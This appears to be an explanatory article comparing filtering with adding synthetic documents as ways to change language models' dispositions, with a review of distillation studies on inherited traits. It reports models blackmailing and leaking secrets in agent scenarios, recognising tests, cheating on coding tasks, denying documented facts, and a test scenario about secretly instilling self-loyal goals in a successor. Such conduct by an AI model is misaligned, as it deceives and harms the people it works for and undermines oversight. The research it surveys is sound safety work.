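# Adding good examples or deleting bad ones: two ways to change a language model's dispositions through its training text

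## What does it mean to change a disposition by editing training text?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Developers train it on a very large body of text, the corpus, using a process that adjusts billions of numbers inside the model (its parameters) until its predictions fit the text. The model acquires grammar and facts this way, along with habits of behaviour such as flattering the user or admitting mistakes. A developer who dislikes one of these habits can delete documents in which it appears from the corpus, or add documents in which the opposite happens.

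### The stages of training

Developers measure a corpus in tokens, the words, parts of words and punctuation marks into which software splits text before a model processes it. In English, a token is roughly three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. The Allen Institute for AI trained its Olmo 3 models, whose data and code are public, on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, or roughly 4.4 trillion words (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the models described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on over 32 trillion tokens. No team can read that much text, so in practice developers edit it with software, using a filter to flag documents for removal or another language model to write new ones.

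Training on this bulk of general text is called pretraining. Next comes midtraining, a shorter stage on selected text such as mathematics, code and worked questions. Developers use the word "midtraining" loosely. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually smaller and more specialised than pretraining, with some general text still mixed in. These stages produce a base model, which can continue a text but does not yet act reliably as an assistant.

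Researchers can then train the base model further on plain documents, which is called continued pretraining. This suits experiments because nobody has to repeat the expensive first stage. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained some of their 6.9-billion-parameter models on one billion extra tokens, half from machine-written documents about AI systems and half from midtraining text. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) is a closely related method in which researchers train a finished model, often one that already works as an assistant, on machine-written documents as if they were more pretraining text.

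Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers. Developers may then show it pairs of answers with the better one marked, or use reinforcement learning, in which they let the model attempt tasks and reward the attempts that succeed.

| Stage | Text | Olmo 3 | Models of Tice and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
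| Pretraining | General text, mostly from the web | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens | 500 billion tokens |
| Midtraining | Selected, higher-quality text | 100 billion, plus 50 to 100 billion for long documents | 50 billion |
| Continued pretraining | Plain documents, after the base model is finished | None | 1 billion, in some models |
| Post-training | Example answers, preference pairs, rewards | 45 billion | About 4 billion of example answers, plus 270,000 preference pairs |

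*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives the post-training figure for Olmo 3, which is less than 1% of the pretraining text. The proportion is similar for SmolLM3, another open model, which had 8 trillion tokens of pretraining and 37.5 billion of post-training. Token counts are a poor guide to influence, however, because post-training comes last and directly affects how the assistant answers.

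### Dispositions and knowledge

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, such as agreeing with whatever the user has just asserted, on any subject. One question is often enough to check whether a model knows the year the Berlin Wall fell, but a disposition shows only in how often the model behaves that way over many different cases.

A model can recall and endorse a set of rules without being disposed to follow them. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model of roughly 100 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about dispatchers of trading ships who follow a charter of seven rules instead of maximising profit. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 example decisions in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice. When the two conflicted in tests, the model followed the charter 90% of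 the time. For a second version, they altered 164 of the examples, or 2%, so that the decisions visibly put profit ahead of the charter, and the rate fell to 13%. Yet in conversation the two versions recalled the rules equally well and endorsed them about equally often. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, a model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its written reasoning and then made the profitable choice.

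An edit to the training text can therefore teach a model about good behaviour without changing how it behaves. Asking the model to explain or endorse the rules would not reveal this failure.

### How a description can change behaviour

A model that trains on rude dialogues predictably becomes rude, but it is less obvious why an essay about AI systems, with no dialogue in it, should affect how a model acts. The usual explanation is out-of-context learning, in which the model takes in a statement during training and later applies it when the statement is not in the prompt. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, illustrates the underlying ability with a question about who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that answers "Camilo José Cela" without writing down any steps must have combined two facts that are not in the prompt.

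In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested whether the same thing can happen with behaviour. They fine-tuned existing models, including the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. The training text described one chatbot, Pangolin, as answering in German, but included no examples of its answers. The researchers then asked the model to reply as Pangolin to an ordinary English question, such as one about the weather, and counted a reply in German as a success.

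The models failed with a standard training set but succeeded once the researchers had paraphrased each description in 300 ways. Larger models did better. Accuracy stayed near zero when every description repeated the same wording, but rose above an untrained model's 2% when a tenth of the descriptions were paraphrases. The models had partial success on a harder version of the test, which named only the company that made Pangolin, so that they had to connect two separate descriptions.

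Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, trained GPT-4o, a later and stronger model, on descriptions of invented chatbots, again without sample dialogues. They then trained it step by step to behave like one of those chatbots. The model showed more of that chatbot's characteristic behaviour if it had been trained on the description first. A description that does little on its own may therefore still affect the results of later training.

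Another account is the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues proposed in 2026 and which *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) builds on. Under this account, a language model learns during pretraining to imitate many characters, each with its own traits and values. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the assistant, which inherits traits from the characters in the corpus. Tice and colleagues describe a similar idea, the alignment prior, which is the mix of good and bad behaviour that a base model draws on when prompted to act as a particular persona, such as an AI assistant.

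If descriptions of AI systems can work in this way, the corpus poses a problem, because much of what people have written about AI concerns machines that deceive their makers or refuse to be switched off. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who posts online as TurnTrout, described this problem in an essay of 2 March 2025, *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. His hypothesis, self-fulfilling misalignment, is that training a powerful model to predict text about powerful models with bad goals makes it more likely to adopt bad goals itself. For this to happen, the model must learn from the corpus that AI systems tend to behave badly, it must apply the category "AI system" to its own role, and the resulting expectation must remain strong enough after post-training to affect what it does.

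Turner directed his proposals at training. He asked for a dataset to measure the effect in existing models, then small comparisons of remedies, then a large trial at an AI company. He added that he was not asking pessimists about AI to stop publishing.

The chatbot experiments support the idea that a model trained on descriptions of a behavior can start to act that way, but they tested harmless traits and relied on heavy paraphrasing. Turner himself called the hypothesis still "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects post-training to affect a model's alignment much more than pretraining does. That objection is about the size of the effect, and settling it requires training models on different text and comparing them.

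### Four ways to edit ten documents

Suppose a developer wants a model that accepts shutdown, and the training corpus contains ten documents about AI systems being shut down. Six describe a system resisting. One of these is a novel in which a ship's computer locks out the crew, and another is a forum thread where users speculate about how a machine might hide copies of itself. Two are neutral encyclopedia entries on AI systems and off-switches. The other two are short stories in which the system hands over its unfinished work and lets the technician turn it off.

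**Deletion**, or filtering, removes the six documents in which the system resists.

**Addition** keeps all ten and adds text that shows the wanted behaviour. The developer can repeat the two good stories (upsampling) or have a language model write, say, twenty new documents. Some of these may be counterexample documents, in which the system has the means and a reason to resist shutdown, so a reader would expect it to resist, but it accepts.

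**Swapping** replaces each of the six texts with a new version in the same place in the corpus. The novel is still about a ship's computer and is about the same length, but the computer now opens the doors and reports its own fault.

**Relabelling** means marking the six texts as bad without changing their wording. The mark can be an opening sentence stating that the machine in the story acts wrongly, or a special tag that the developer attaches only to such texts.

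| Edit | System resists | Neutral | System accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Deletion | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Addition of twenty new documents | 6 | 2 | 22 | 30 |
| Swapping | 0 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Relabelling | 6, all marked as bad | 2 | 2 | 10 |

If a model simply copied the proportions in its text, deletion would work better than addition here, because it cuts the share of resisting machines to zero while addition cuts it only to a fifth. But deletion also leaves six gaps in the corpus. If the developer leaves them empty, the model trains on less text. Filling them is another edit, and six new stories about obedient machines would turn the deletion into something close to a swap. Tice and colleagues used neutral material. Their filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text, which they replaced by resampling at random from the documents they had kept, so only 453.5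 billion of the 500 billion training tokens were distinct.

The effect also depends on how much the filter removes. Tice and colleagues removed general discussion of AI as well as hostile portrayals of intelligent machines. A filter that broad would probably remove all ten of the documents above, including the two stories in which the system behaves well. The model would then be trained on almost no text about AI systems and shutdown, so its behaviour when facing shutdown would have to come from other text, perhaps stories about people who face death or dismissal.

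### Measuring a disposition

The simplest way to measure a model's dispositions is a personality questionnaire. Tice and colleagues used TRAIT, a set of multiple-choice questions on the "Big Five" personality traits and the "dark triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Each question has four answers, two of which indicate a high level of the trait, and the score is how often the model picks one of those two. However, a model's account of itself may not match its behavior.

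Models' descriptions of themselves can differ greatly from their behaviour. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), Contreras wrote 300 items about habits typical of language models, such as needless refusals, and put each item to 25 models thirty times. He also had 151 people rate a sample of the models' responses to ordinary requests. The average correlation between self-description and human rating was 0.09, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The human ratings agreed far better with those of a panel of AI judges, at 0.51, so the behaviour was visible enough to rate. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) had already found a mismatch between self-reported traits and behaviour using questionnaires designed for humans. According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), such findings have led researchers to study what models choose in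 detailed scenarios.

Tice and colleagues used a simple version of that approach, with 4,174 scenarios that each offer two options. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. A model's misalignment rate is the share of questions on which it picks the bad action. Models are sensitive to wording and to the order of the answers, so the researchers asked every question in eight formats, with each option first in half of them. Two-option scenarios may not show what a model would do when nobody lists the choices and the situation unfolds over many steps.

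The framing of a question affects a model's answer even when the options are fixed. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) presents the same lettered options in two separate conversations. In one, the model chooses what would be right for a third party to do. In the other, the model is cast as the agent, and its choice is logged as an action. The difference between the answers is the "judgment-action gap".

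Open-ended agent scenarios come closest to real use. The tester gives the model a job, some tools and a conflict, and watches what it does. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the best-known example, from 2025, in which Lynch and colleagues let models from several developers send email and read confidential files inside a fictional company. Some of the models blackmailed officials or leaked secrets to competitors, though they had scored well on ordinary safety tests. Results differ widely between models. In *AM-Bench* (2026), a newer suite of such scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro took the improper opportunity in 62% of cases, GPT-5.5 in about 4% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 0.2%.

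Agent scenarios can fail to show how a model behaves in real use if it recognises that it is being tested. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), GPT 5.2 identified a scenario as an evaluation in seven runs out of ten when the prompt asked it to judge, although the question may have tipped it off. Agent scenarios also demand tool use and long-context reasoning, which Tice and colleagues note their small models lack, so their comparison of adding with deleting rests mainly on two-option questions.

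## What happens when adding and deleting are tried on the same model?

Tice and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of adding and deleting to date. They trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model several times, changing little besides the text about AI systems, and asked every version the same two-option questions. Deleting nearly all text about AI lowered the misalignment rate. Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems lowered it much further, even though the text about hostile machines stayed in the corpus. They released the paper in January 2026 and published it at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning.

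### How the versions differed

Every version trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion of midtraining text, which included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to teach the models the test format. The unfiltered version trained on this corpus unchanged.

To choose which documents to delete, the researchers wrote a blocklist of terms. The filter removed any document containing a term such as "Skynet", "OpenAI", "LLM" or "transformer". Other terms, such as "robot" and "AI", counted only if a word such as "kills" or "dangerous" also appeared in the document. The researchers checked the list against 529 documents they had labelled themselves. They wanted it to catch all 230 that showed AI systems or other intelligent non-humans in conflict with people, while flagging less than 10% of the training data. The finished list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining text and 7.88% of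 the midtraining text.

For the addition, they had other language models write almost 15 million documents, about 11 billion tokens. These took the form of research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, science fiction and film plot summaries. In each one, an AI system faces a difficult choice and takes either the aligned or the misaligned action, and the text explains why it passed over the alternative. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reuses the documents and reprints part of an aligned one. That document outlines a film in which Astra, an AI monitor in a data centre, reviews code written by another AI and chooses honesty over deception.

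One version of the model trained on the unfiltered corpus plus 5 billion tokens of aligned documents during pretraining and 500 million more during midtraining, about 1% of each stage. Another trained on the same corpus plus the same amount of misaligned documents. A version that combined the two methods trained on the filtered corpus plus aligned documents.

Claude Opus 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, wrote the test questions. It based 2,671 of them on blog posts, essays, podcast transcripts and a fictional scenario about AI risk, and another 1,503 on the ten chapters of a textbook on AI safety. The researchers generated their documents from the first set only, averaging about 2,800 aligned and 2,800 misaligned documents per question. They held back the textbook questions to test whether any effect would extend to situations the added documents were not written to match.

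### Results before post-training

The base models picked the misaligned action at these rates:

| Version | Questions behind the added documents | Held-out textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Aligned text added | 9% | 6% |
| Filtered, with aligned text added | 4% | 4% |
| Misaligned text added | 51% | 40% |

Deletion lowered the rate by 14 percentage points on the first set of questions and by 18 on the held-out set. Addition lowered it by 36 and 34 points, respectively. Addition was also a much smaller edit, since the aligned documents added 5 billion tokens, whereas the filter flagged about 46 billion tokens of pretraining text. Filtering a corpus that already included the aligned documents lowered the rate by only another 5 points on the first set and 2 on the held-out set. Tice and colleagues judged that gain too small to justify the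 work of filtering and the risk of throwing away useful text.

The misaligned documents had a much weaker effect than the aligned ones. They raised the misalignment rate by 6 points on the questions they matched and left it unchanged on the held-out set. The corpus already contained a lot of text about hostile machines, so five billion more tokens of it may have added little new information. Unexpectedly, this model's misalignment rate fell during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although misaligned documents made up the same share of its text as before. The researchers found no obvious error in their set-up that would explain the drop.

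A rate of 45% is close to the 50% that a model would score by guessing on two-option questions. Overall, the unfiltered version and the version with misaligned text were both close to guessing, and neither clearly favored the misaligned action. Deleting bad examples moved the model from near-indifference to a moderate preference for the aligned action, and adding good ones produced a strong preference.

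Some of the difference could come from choosing options by their position in the list. The unfiltered version was more likely than any other to do this, which pulls a score towards 50% when the options appear in both orders. But in most question formats, the models chose the first option between 40% and 60% of the time, as they would if they chose by position on at most a fifth of the questions. That would raise a rate of 31% to only about 35%, so position probably explains just a few of the 14 points between the filtered and unfiltered versions.

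### Results after post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave every version the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by preference pairs, based on the recipe for Olmo 3. They tested the results with several system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. Without a system prompt, the rates were:

| Version | Before post-training | After post-training | After post-training, held-out questions |
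|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 35% | 29% |
| Filtered | 31% | 31% | 25% |
| Aligned text added | 9% | 13% | 10% |
| Filtered, with aligned text added | 4% | 16% | 13% |
| Misaligned text added | 51% | 27% | 19% |

Most of the benefit of deletion disappeared after post-training, which improved the unfiltered version but not the filtered one. The gap between them on the first set of questions shrank from 14 points to 4. Addition kept more of its benefit, 22 of the original 36 points. Combining the two methods no longer helped, except when the system prompt told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. With that prompt, the combined version scored slightly better than the one with aligned text alone (7% against 9%). Otherwise it scored slightly worse.

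Both versions with aligned text became somewhat more misaligned during post-training. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a difference in subject matter. The safety examples in the post-training data mostly concern users who ask for something dangerous or toxic, while the added documents concern AI systems that might deceive people or seek power. Post-training therefore did little to reinforce what the model had learned from those documents.

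The small remaining benefit of deletion grew when the system prompt mentioned AI. With the prompt "You are an AI assistant", the unfiltered version's rate rose from 35% to 41%, while the filtered version's stayed at 31%. On the held-out questions, the unfiltered version's rate rose from 29% to 39% and the filtered version's from 25% to 26%. This fits the hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment well, since the filtered version had learned very little about AI systems that the label "AI" could trigger. But the same prompt lowered the rate of Llama-2 7B, an older Meta model, from 44% to 30%, possibly because Llama-2's own post-training had linked the phrase with cautious answers.

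The oddest result is that the version with misaligned text, trained on more than five billion tokens about misbehaving AI systems, ended up less misaligned than both the unfiltered and the filtered versions on both sets of questions and with every system prompt. Tice and colleagues suggest that training on many examples of bad behaviour early may make it easier for post-training to target that behaviour. Timing seems to matter, because models that received misaligned text only late in training remained worse than the unfiltered version. But the result comes from a single run, which also behaved strangely during midtraining, and an accident of that run could also explain it.

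### Weaknesses of the comparison

The deletion was less precisely targeted than the addition. The terms that most often triggered the blocklist included technical ones such as "machine learning" and "neural networks", and one document it caught was a news report about a public meeting on the ethics of military AI at Carnegie Mellon University. Tice and colleagues chose a broad filter to be confident that little discussion of AI remained, but they say such a filter is probably unsuitable for commercial training.

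The experiment did not test a filter that removed only the hostile portrayals. Such a filter might have done better, since the model would still have had good examples to learn from, or worse, since more borderline material would have remained. The drop from 45% to 31% therefore shows that text about AI affects the misalignment rate, but not that the hostile portrayals were responsible.

The aligned documents had a further advantage, because the researchers wrote them to match the test. For each question in the first set, the model had trained on thousands of documents in which an AI system faced a similar situation and chose correctly. The rate on the held-out questions fell from 40% to 6%, so the model had not simply memorised answers. But the same language model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and about the same kinds of risk, so this result shows only that the effect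 extends to new scenarios of a familiar type. The researchers also tried fiction about friendly AI systems, which had much less effect on the score.

The questions are also easy for a strong model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 picked the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. This confirms that the researchers labelled the options correctly. It also means that a model could score well by learning to recognise the responsible-sounding option, whatever it would do in a real task.

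Each version cost about $35,000 to train, and the researchers trained each one only once. Their error bars cover variation between the eight question formats but not between training runs on the same text, although Tice and colleagues cite research suggesting that such runs usually turn out alike. The 4-point gap between the filtered and unfiltered versions after post-training could easily be noise from this second source, but a 22-point gap is much less likely to be.

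An ordinary model can do about as well without any of these edits. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored 15% on the first set of questions and 11% on the held-out set, compared with 13% and 10% for the version with aligned text. Its predecessor, OLMo-2 7B, scored 17% and 12%. Tice and colleagues had largely copied Olmo 3's post-training, yet their unfiltered version scored 35%. The difference probably comes from Olmo 3's base model, which trained on roughly ten times as much text, or from its final stage of reinforcement learning, which they left out. In either case, the aligned text improved a fairly weak model, and a developer with a better one may have less to gain.

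### Personality tests

Tice and colleagues also gave their models the TRAIT personality questions to see whether the edits had affected more than conduct in high-stakes scenarios. Before post-training, the filtered version scored higher than the unfiltered one on narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Its scores were closer to 50%, the level that guessing produces. The researchers suggest that this reflects guessing rather than worse character, since a model trained on almost no text about AI probably had little idea how an "AI system" would answer.

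Ignorance of this kind cannot fully explain how the filtered version answered the misalignment questions. Guessing would have pushed its rate of misaligned choices up towards 50%, but the rate fell to 31%. Something in the text that was not about AI, or in the wording of the options, must have made the model more likely to choose the aligned action.

The version with aligned text scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy than the unfiltered version and the one with misaligned text. On the Big Five traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness, the versions hardly differed, except that the filtered version's scores drifted towards chance. Post-training removed most of the differences in the darker traits. The documents seem to have affected the model's choices in the situations they described and to have had little effect on its personality in general.

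### Replications and larger models

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (August 2026) reports an independent comparison of both methods. The researchers trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens and used a classifier, a program that sorts documents into categories, to find harmful text. In the filtered version, the model did not learn from the 5.5% of the text that the classifier rated harmful. In other versions, the researchers kept that text and added comments to all of the harmful documents and an equal quantity of harmless ones. In these comments, which averaged 53 tokens, an assistant character assesses the passage against a written set of values. The comments made up about half a percent of the training text, and every version received the same post-training.

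The researchers then tested the models on moral dilemmas that another group had written, some of which offer a risky action such as deceiving people. The model trained on comments from the start chose the risky action about 18 percentage points less often than the untouched model. Filtering produced no such improvement. The models with comments from the start also put the values of truthfulness and justice first, while the untouched and filtered models favoured learning and creativity. In a smaller trial, which trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, the gain on the dilemmas was only about 2 points, so experiments on very small models may miss the effect.

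These results support adding over deleting, and they avoid one weakness of the earlier comparison because the researchers did not write the comments to match the dilemmas. But the two studies deleted different things. A classifier for harmful content would probably let through most essays about scheming machines, which contain no abuse or dangerous instructions, and this would help explain why the filter had no effect on dilemmas about AI. Adding the comments is also partly relabelling, since half of the documents with comments are harmful. And the gain on the dilemmas appeared only when post-training used example answers in the same style as the comments, not when it used ordinary ones.

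In March 2026, OpenAI tested addition, but not deletion, on a larger and more capable model. The model was about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's commercial reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the aligned documents from Tice and colleagues, trained another on as many tokens of the misaligned ones, and gave a third copy neither set. They then trained all three to reason through math and coding problems, using both imitation of examples and reinforcement learning. They left out safety training so that it would not hide the effect of the documents.

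On the original two-option questions, the copy trained with aligned documents did best and the copy trained with misaligned documents did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and all three copies chose the aligned action much more often. On seven sets of more realistic, conversational tests, the copies with aligned and misaligned documents clearly differed on only two. The copy with aligned documents did better in a scenario that gives the model an incentive to blackmail someone, and the copy with misaligned documents did better on a benchmark about concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the untouched copy on all seven. Perhaps training on documents about alignment helped, regardless of how the AI systems in them behaved.

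OpenAI also gave the three copies agent tasks, including some that tempted them to break rules secretly and coding problems that they could pass only by cheating. On average, the copies did not differ significantly. This is the strongest evidence against relying on the two-option results, because the documents that changed those answers had no consistent effect on what the model did in these tasks. But it is not a full test of the original method, because OpenAI added about a sixteenth as many tokens, and only after pretraining. Its researchers acknowledge that this may have been too little text or too late.

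Reinforcement learning may be part of why the effect faded. Baines and colleagues saw something similar in their ship-dispatch experiment with a 26-billion-parameter model. When the model learned the task by imitating example decisions, documents about the charter made it follow the charter 34 percentage points more often than a model without them. When it learned the task by reinforcement learning, without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points.

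Results can also change with the size of the model. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method on models with 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters. The researchers added documents about a mode, named by an invented word, in which AI systems are allowed to misbehave. They then trained the models to give risky advice in that mode and tested them outside it. The 120-billion-parameter model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had not trained on the documents. The results did not carry over reliably to the smaller and larger models. This is a reason to be cautious about extending any result from 6.9 billion parameters to the leading models, though the paper did not compare adding with deleting.

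Many of the researchers behind the original comparison work at Geodesic Research, a non-profit in Cambridge, England. The group now describes alignment pretraining as "not a one-size-fits-all solution" and notes that models in replications have deteriorated under reinforcement learning. It is moving from full pretraining runs to midtraining larger open models. Midtraining suits addition because researchers can train an existing base model on extra documents. To test deletion from the pretraining corpus, they have to train a new model from the beginning, which is far more expensive at larger sizes. The larger experiments published by early December 2026 therefore tested only addition.

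## Why can a trait survive when the examples that show it are deleted?

The best evidence on why deletion falls short comes from supervised fine-tuning, not pretraining. Fine-tuning data pairs prompts with example answers, often written by another language model, the teacher. Researchers call training on a teacher's answers distillation. The model being trained, the student, picks up the teacher's skills and sometimes its unwanted habits. Several researchers have deleted the answers that show such a habit and found that the student acquired it anyway.

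Explanations that depend on a single author are weaker for pretraining than for fine-tuning. One teacher, or a handful, writes the fine-tuning answers, so they share a style and perhaps a character, whereas millions of people wrote the text on the web. But in both stages, when a situation is missing from the training data, the model can draw only on the text that remains. The filtered model of Tice and colleagues had to answer questions about AI this way.

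Fine-tuning is also important, at least for Google's Gemini models. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* compared the commercial versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The two kinds scored similarly on tests of misaligned decisions, unsafe answers and cheating at programming tasks, so the later training stages had changed these traits little. The researchers warn that this may not hold for other model families.

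### Swapping answers and dropping them

Josh Engels and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (June 2026), traced three traits that Gemini 3 Flash has after SFT and Olmo 3 lacks:

- Date confusion is doubt that the year is really 2026. The test was 800 requests to summarise documents dated 2026.
- Blackmail is the behaviour that Lynch and colleagues found in their fictional company. The test was a modified version of that scenario.
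- Negative emotion is the distress a model expresses when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong. An AI grader scored its intensity from 0 to 10.

The researchers drew 10,000 prompts at random from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and paired them with four different sets of answers. One set was the original answers from the Olmo data, which two Chinese models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, had written. The other three came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and two more Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. The researchers trained the Gemini 3 Flash base model on each set separately. Because the prompts and the base model were the same, any difference between the resulting students had to come from the answers.

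Date confusion and blackmail persisted when the student trained on Gemini's answers, but not when it trained on Olmo's. With the other teachers, too, the student's scores tended to follow the teacher's, but only loosely. Students showed less date confusion and more blackmail than their teachers. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when Olmo's prompts replaced Gemini's usual ones, and the choice of teacher made little difference.

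Engels and Nanda then mixed the two sets, pairing a random share of the prompts with Gemini's answers and the rest with Olmo's. Date confusion rose smoothly as Gemini's share grew, which suggests that this trait builds up gradually over many answers. Blackmail rose less regularly, and a fairly small share of Gemini answers seemed enough to produce it.

Some answers still mattered more than others. An AI grader found 734 prompts for which Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date. The researchers tried replacing the answers to these prompts and, separately, dropping the prompts altogether:

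| Training set | Answers on the 734 date prompts | Answers on the other 9,266 | Date confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Gemini | Gemini | Gemini | Present |
| Date answers swapped | Olmo | Gemini | Absent |
| Date prompts dropped | None | Gemini | Present, almost unchanged |
| All Olmo | Olmo | Olmo | Absent |
| Date answers swapped | Gemini | Olmo | Present |
| Date prompts dropped | None | Olmo | Absent |

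Blackmail followed the same pattern with the 540 prompts for which either model's answer involved role-play.

Swapping and dropping remove the same 734 Gemini answers and differ only in that swapping replaces them with 734 others. The replacements must therefore account for almost all of the improvement. In the last row of the table, a student with no examples about dates did not become confused when Olmo's answers made up the rest of its data. The lack of date examples was therefore harmless by itself, and the student's behaviour on dates depended on the answers that remained. Engels and Nanda describe this as neighbouring behaviour that "leaks in" once the direct examples are gone.

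The link between role-play and blackmail is less obvious than the link between dates and date confusion. Engels and Nanda think that Gemini often blackmails because it readily plays a role, and that a student model that inherits this readiness also inherits the blackmail. If so, a developer who searched the data for threats or extortion would delete the wrong answers. Many other groups of answers also affected blackmail. The blackmail rate rose when the researchers replaced the answers in Olmo's data with Gemini's for just 89 prompts from a safety dataset, less than 1% of the total. In contrast, none of the other groups they tried affected date confusion more than the group's size would predict.

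The paper presents these results as preliminary. The groups of prompts were chosen largely by guesswork, and the swaps were not repeated on Gemini's own fine-tuning prompts. The blackmail result also depends partly on ability, since Olmo 3 almost never notices that the scenario offers a chance to blackmail anyone. Gemini 3 Flash noticed slightly less often after training on Olmo's answers than after training on the other sets. But it was also the least likely to go through with blackmail when it did notice, so the drop in noticing doesn't fully explain the result.

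### The same test on open models

Arthur Conmy repeated the comparison using models that other researchers can train (*Open distillation of hereditary traits*, 2026). He used 20,000 prompts sampled to match Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and paired teachers and students from different developers.

In the blackmail experiment, the teacher was Google's Gemma 4 31B, which blackmailed in nearly every run of the scenario. The student was Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter NVIDIA model that already worked as an assistant. Conmy identified 844 prompts related to role-play, 4.2% of the total, and either deleted them or replaced Gemma's answers with those of Qwen3.5-9B, which blackmails only 2% of the time.

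| Training given to the student | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 4.7% |
| All of Gemma's answers | 25.8% |
| Role-play prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| Role-play answers replaced | 8.7% |

The blackmail rate with all of Gemma's answers varied from 21% to 31% across three training runs, so deletion had no detectable effect. Replacement lowered the rate well below that range but did not remove the trait completely. Blackmail also did not pass to every student. When Conmy trained the base version of Qwen3.5-9B on Gemma's answers, it blackmailed in at most 1% of runs.

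His experiment on political censorship comes closer to pure addition. When asked about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, Qwen3.5-9B denies documented facts about 44% of the time. The base version of Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, does so about 1% of the time. Conmy trained Llama on Qwen's answers to the 20,000 general prompts, after using a classifier to remove any answers about sensitive Chinese subjects. The classifier found only four. After this training, Llama denied about 35% of the facts, so the trait must have come from answers about other things.

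Conmy next kept the general answers and added 660 prompts about China, about 3% of the enlarged set. Adding them with honest answers from Gemma 3 27B lowered the rate of denial to about 5%, while adding them with Qwen's answers raised it to 48%. There was almost nothing to delete, and adding a small number of honest answers nearly eliminated the behaviour on the test questions. But Conmy calls such fixes "whack-a-mole", because they correct one subject without addressing the underlying cause.

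Censorship does not always pass from teacher to student. *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) used DeepSeek V4 Flash as the teacher. Its censorship score was 45 points higher on questions sensitive in China than on matched control questions. The students learned financial reasoning from its answers but stayed as uncensored as the American model they started from. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla work for CTGT, which released one of these finance models, so they have an interest in the result. The two studies are still compatible, because financial problems give a student fewer chances to pick up a teacher's general manner than 20,000 varied prompts do, and Conmy's student was a small base model with few assistant habits of its own.

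### Five explanations for failed filtering

**Mild examples remain.** A filter catches answers that show a trait plainly but may miss fainter ones. An answer that adds "if the date given is correct" might pass a filter for date confusion and still teach a little of it. Conmy tried stricter filtering on negative emotion, with Gemma 3 27B as the teacher and the base version of Qwen3.5-9B as the student. One pass by an AI grader removed 1,011 of the 20,000 answers, every one in which it found even slight negative emotion, and the student scored 0.68 out of 10. Combining three passes removed 1,988 answers and lowered the score only to 0.63, a difference that chance could explain. A student with a Llama model as its teacher scored clearly lower than both.

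These scores are low on a ten-point scale, and most of the outbursts were minor. Given this result, a stricter version of the same filter is unlikely to solve the problem. The result does not rule out traces too faint for the grader to detect, which could add up over thousands of answers.

Some datasets that pass on a trait may contain no examples of it to delete. Koghuashvili (2026), in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, used a teacher that had learned to favour gambles and sometimes to invent justifications for them. Its students learned to rationalise breaking a rule that required the safe option. This could happen even when the training data contained only dilemmas in which both options were allowed, so a filter for rule-breaking would have found nothing to remove.

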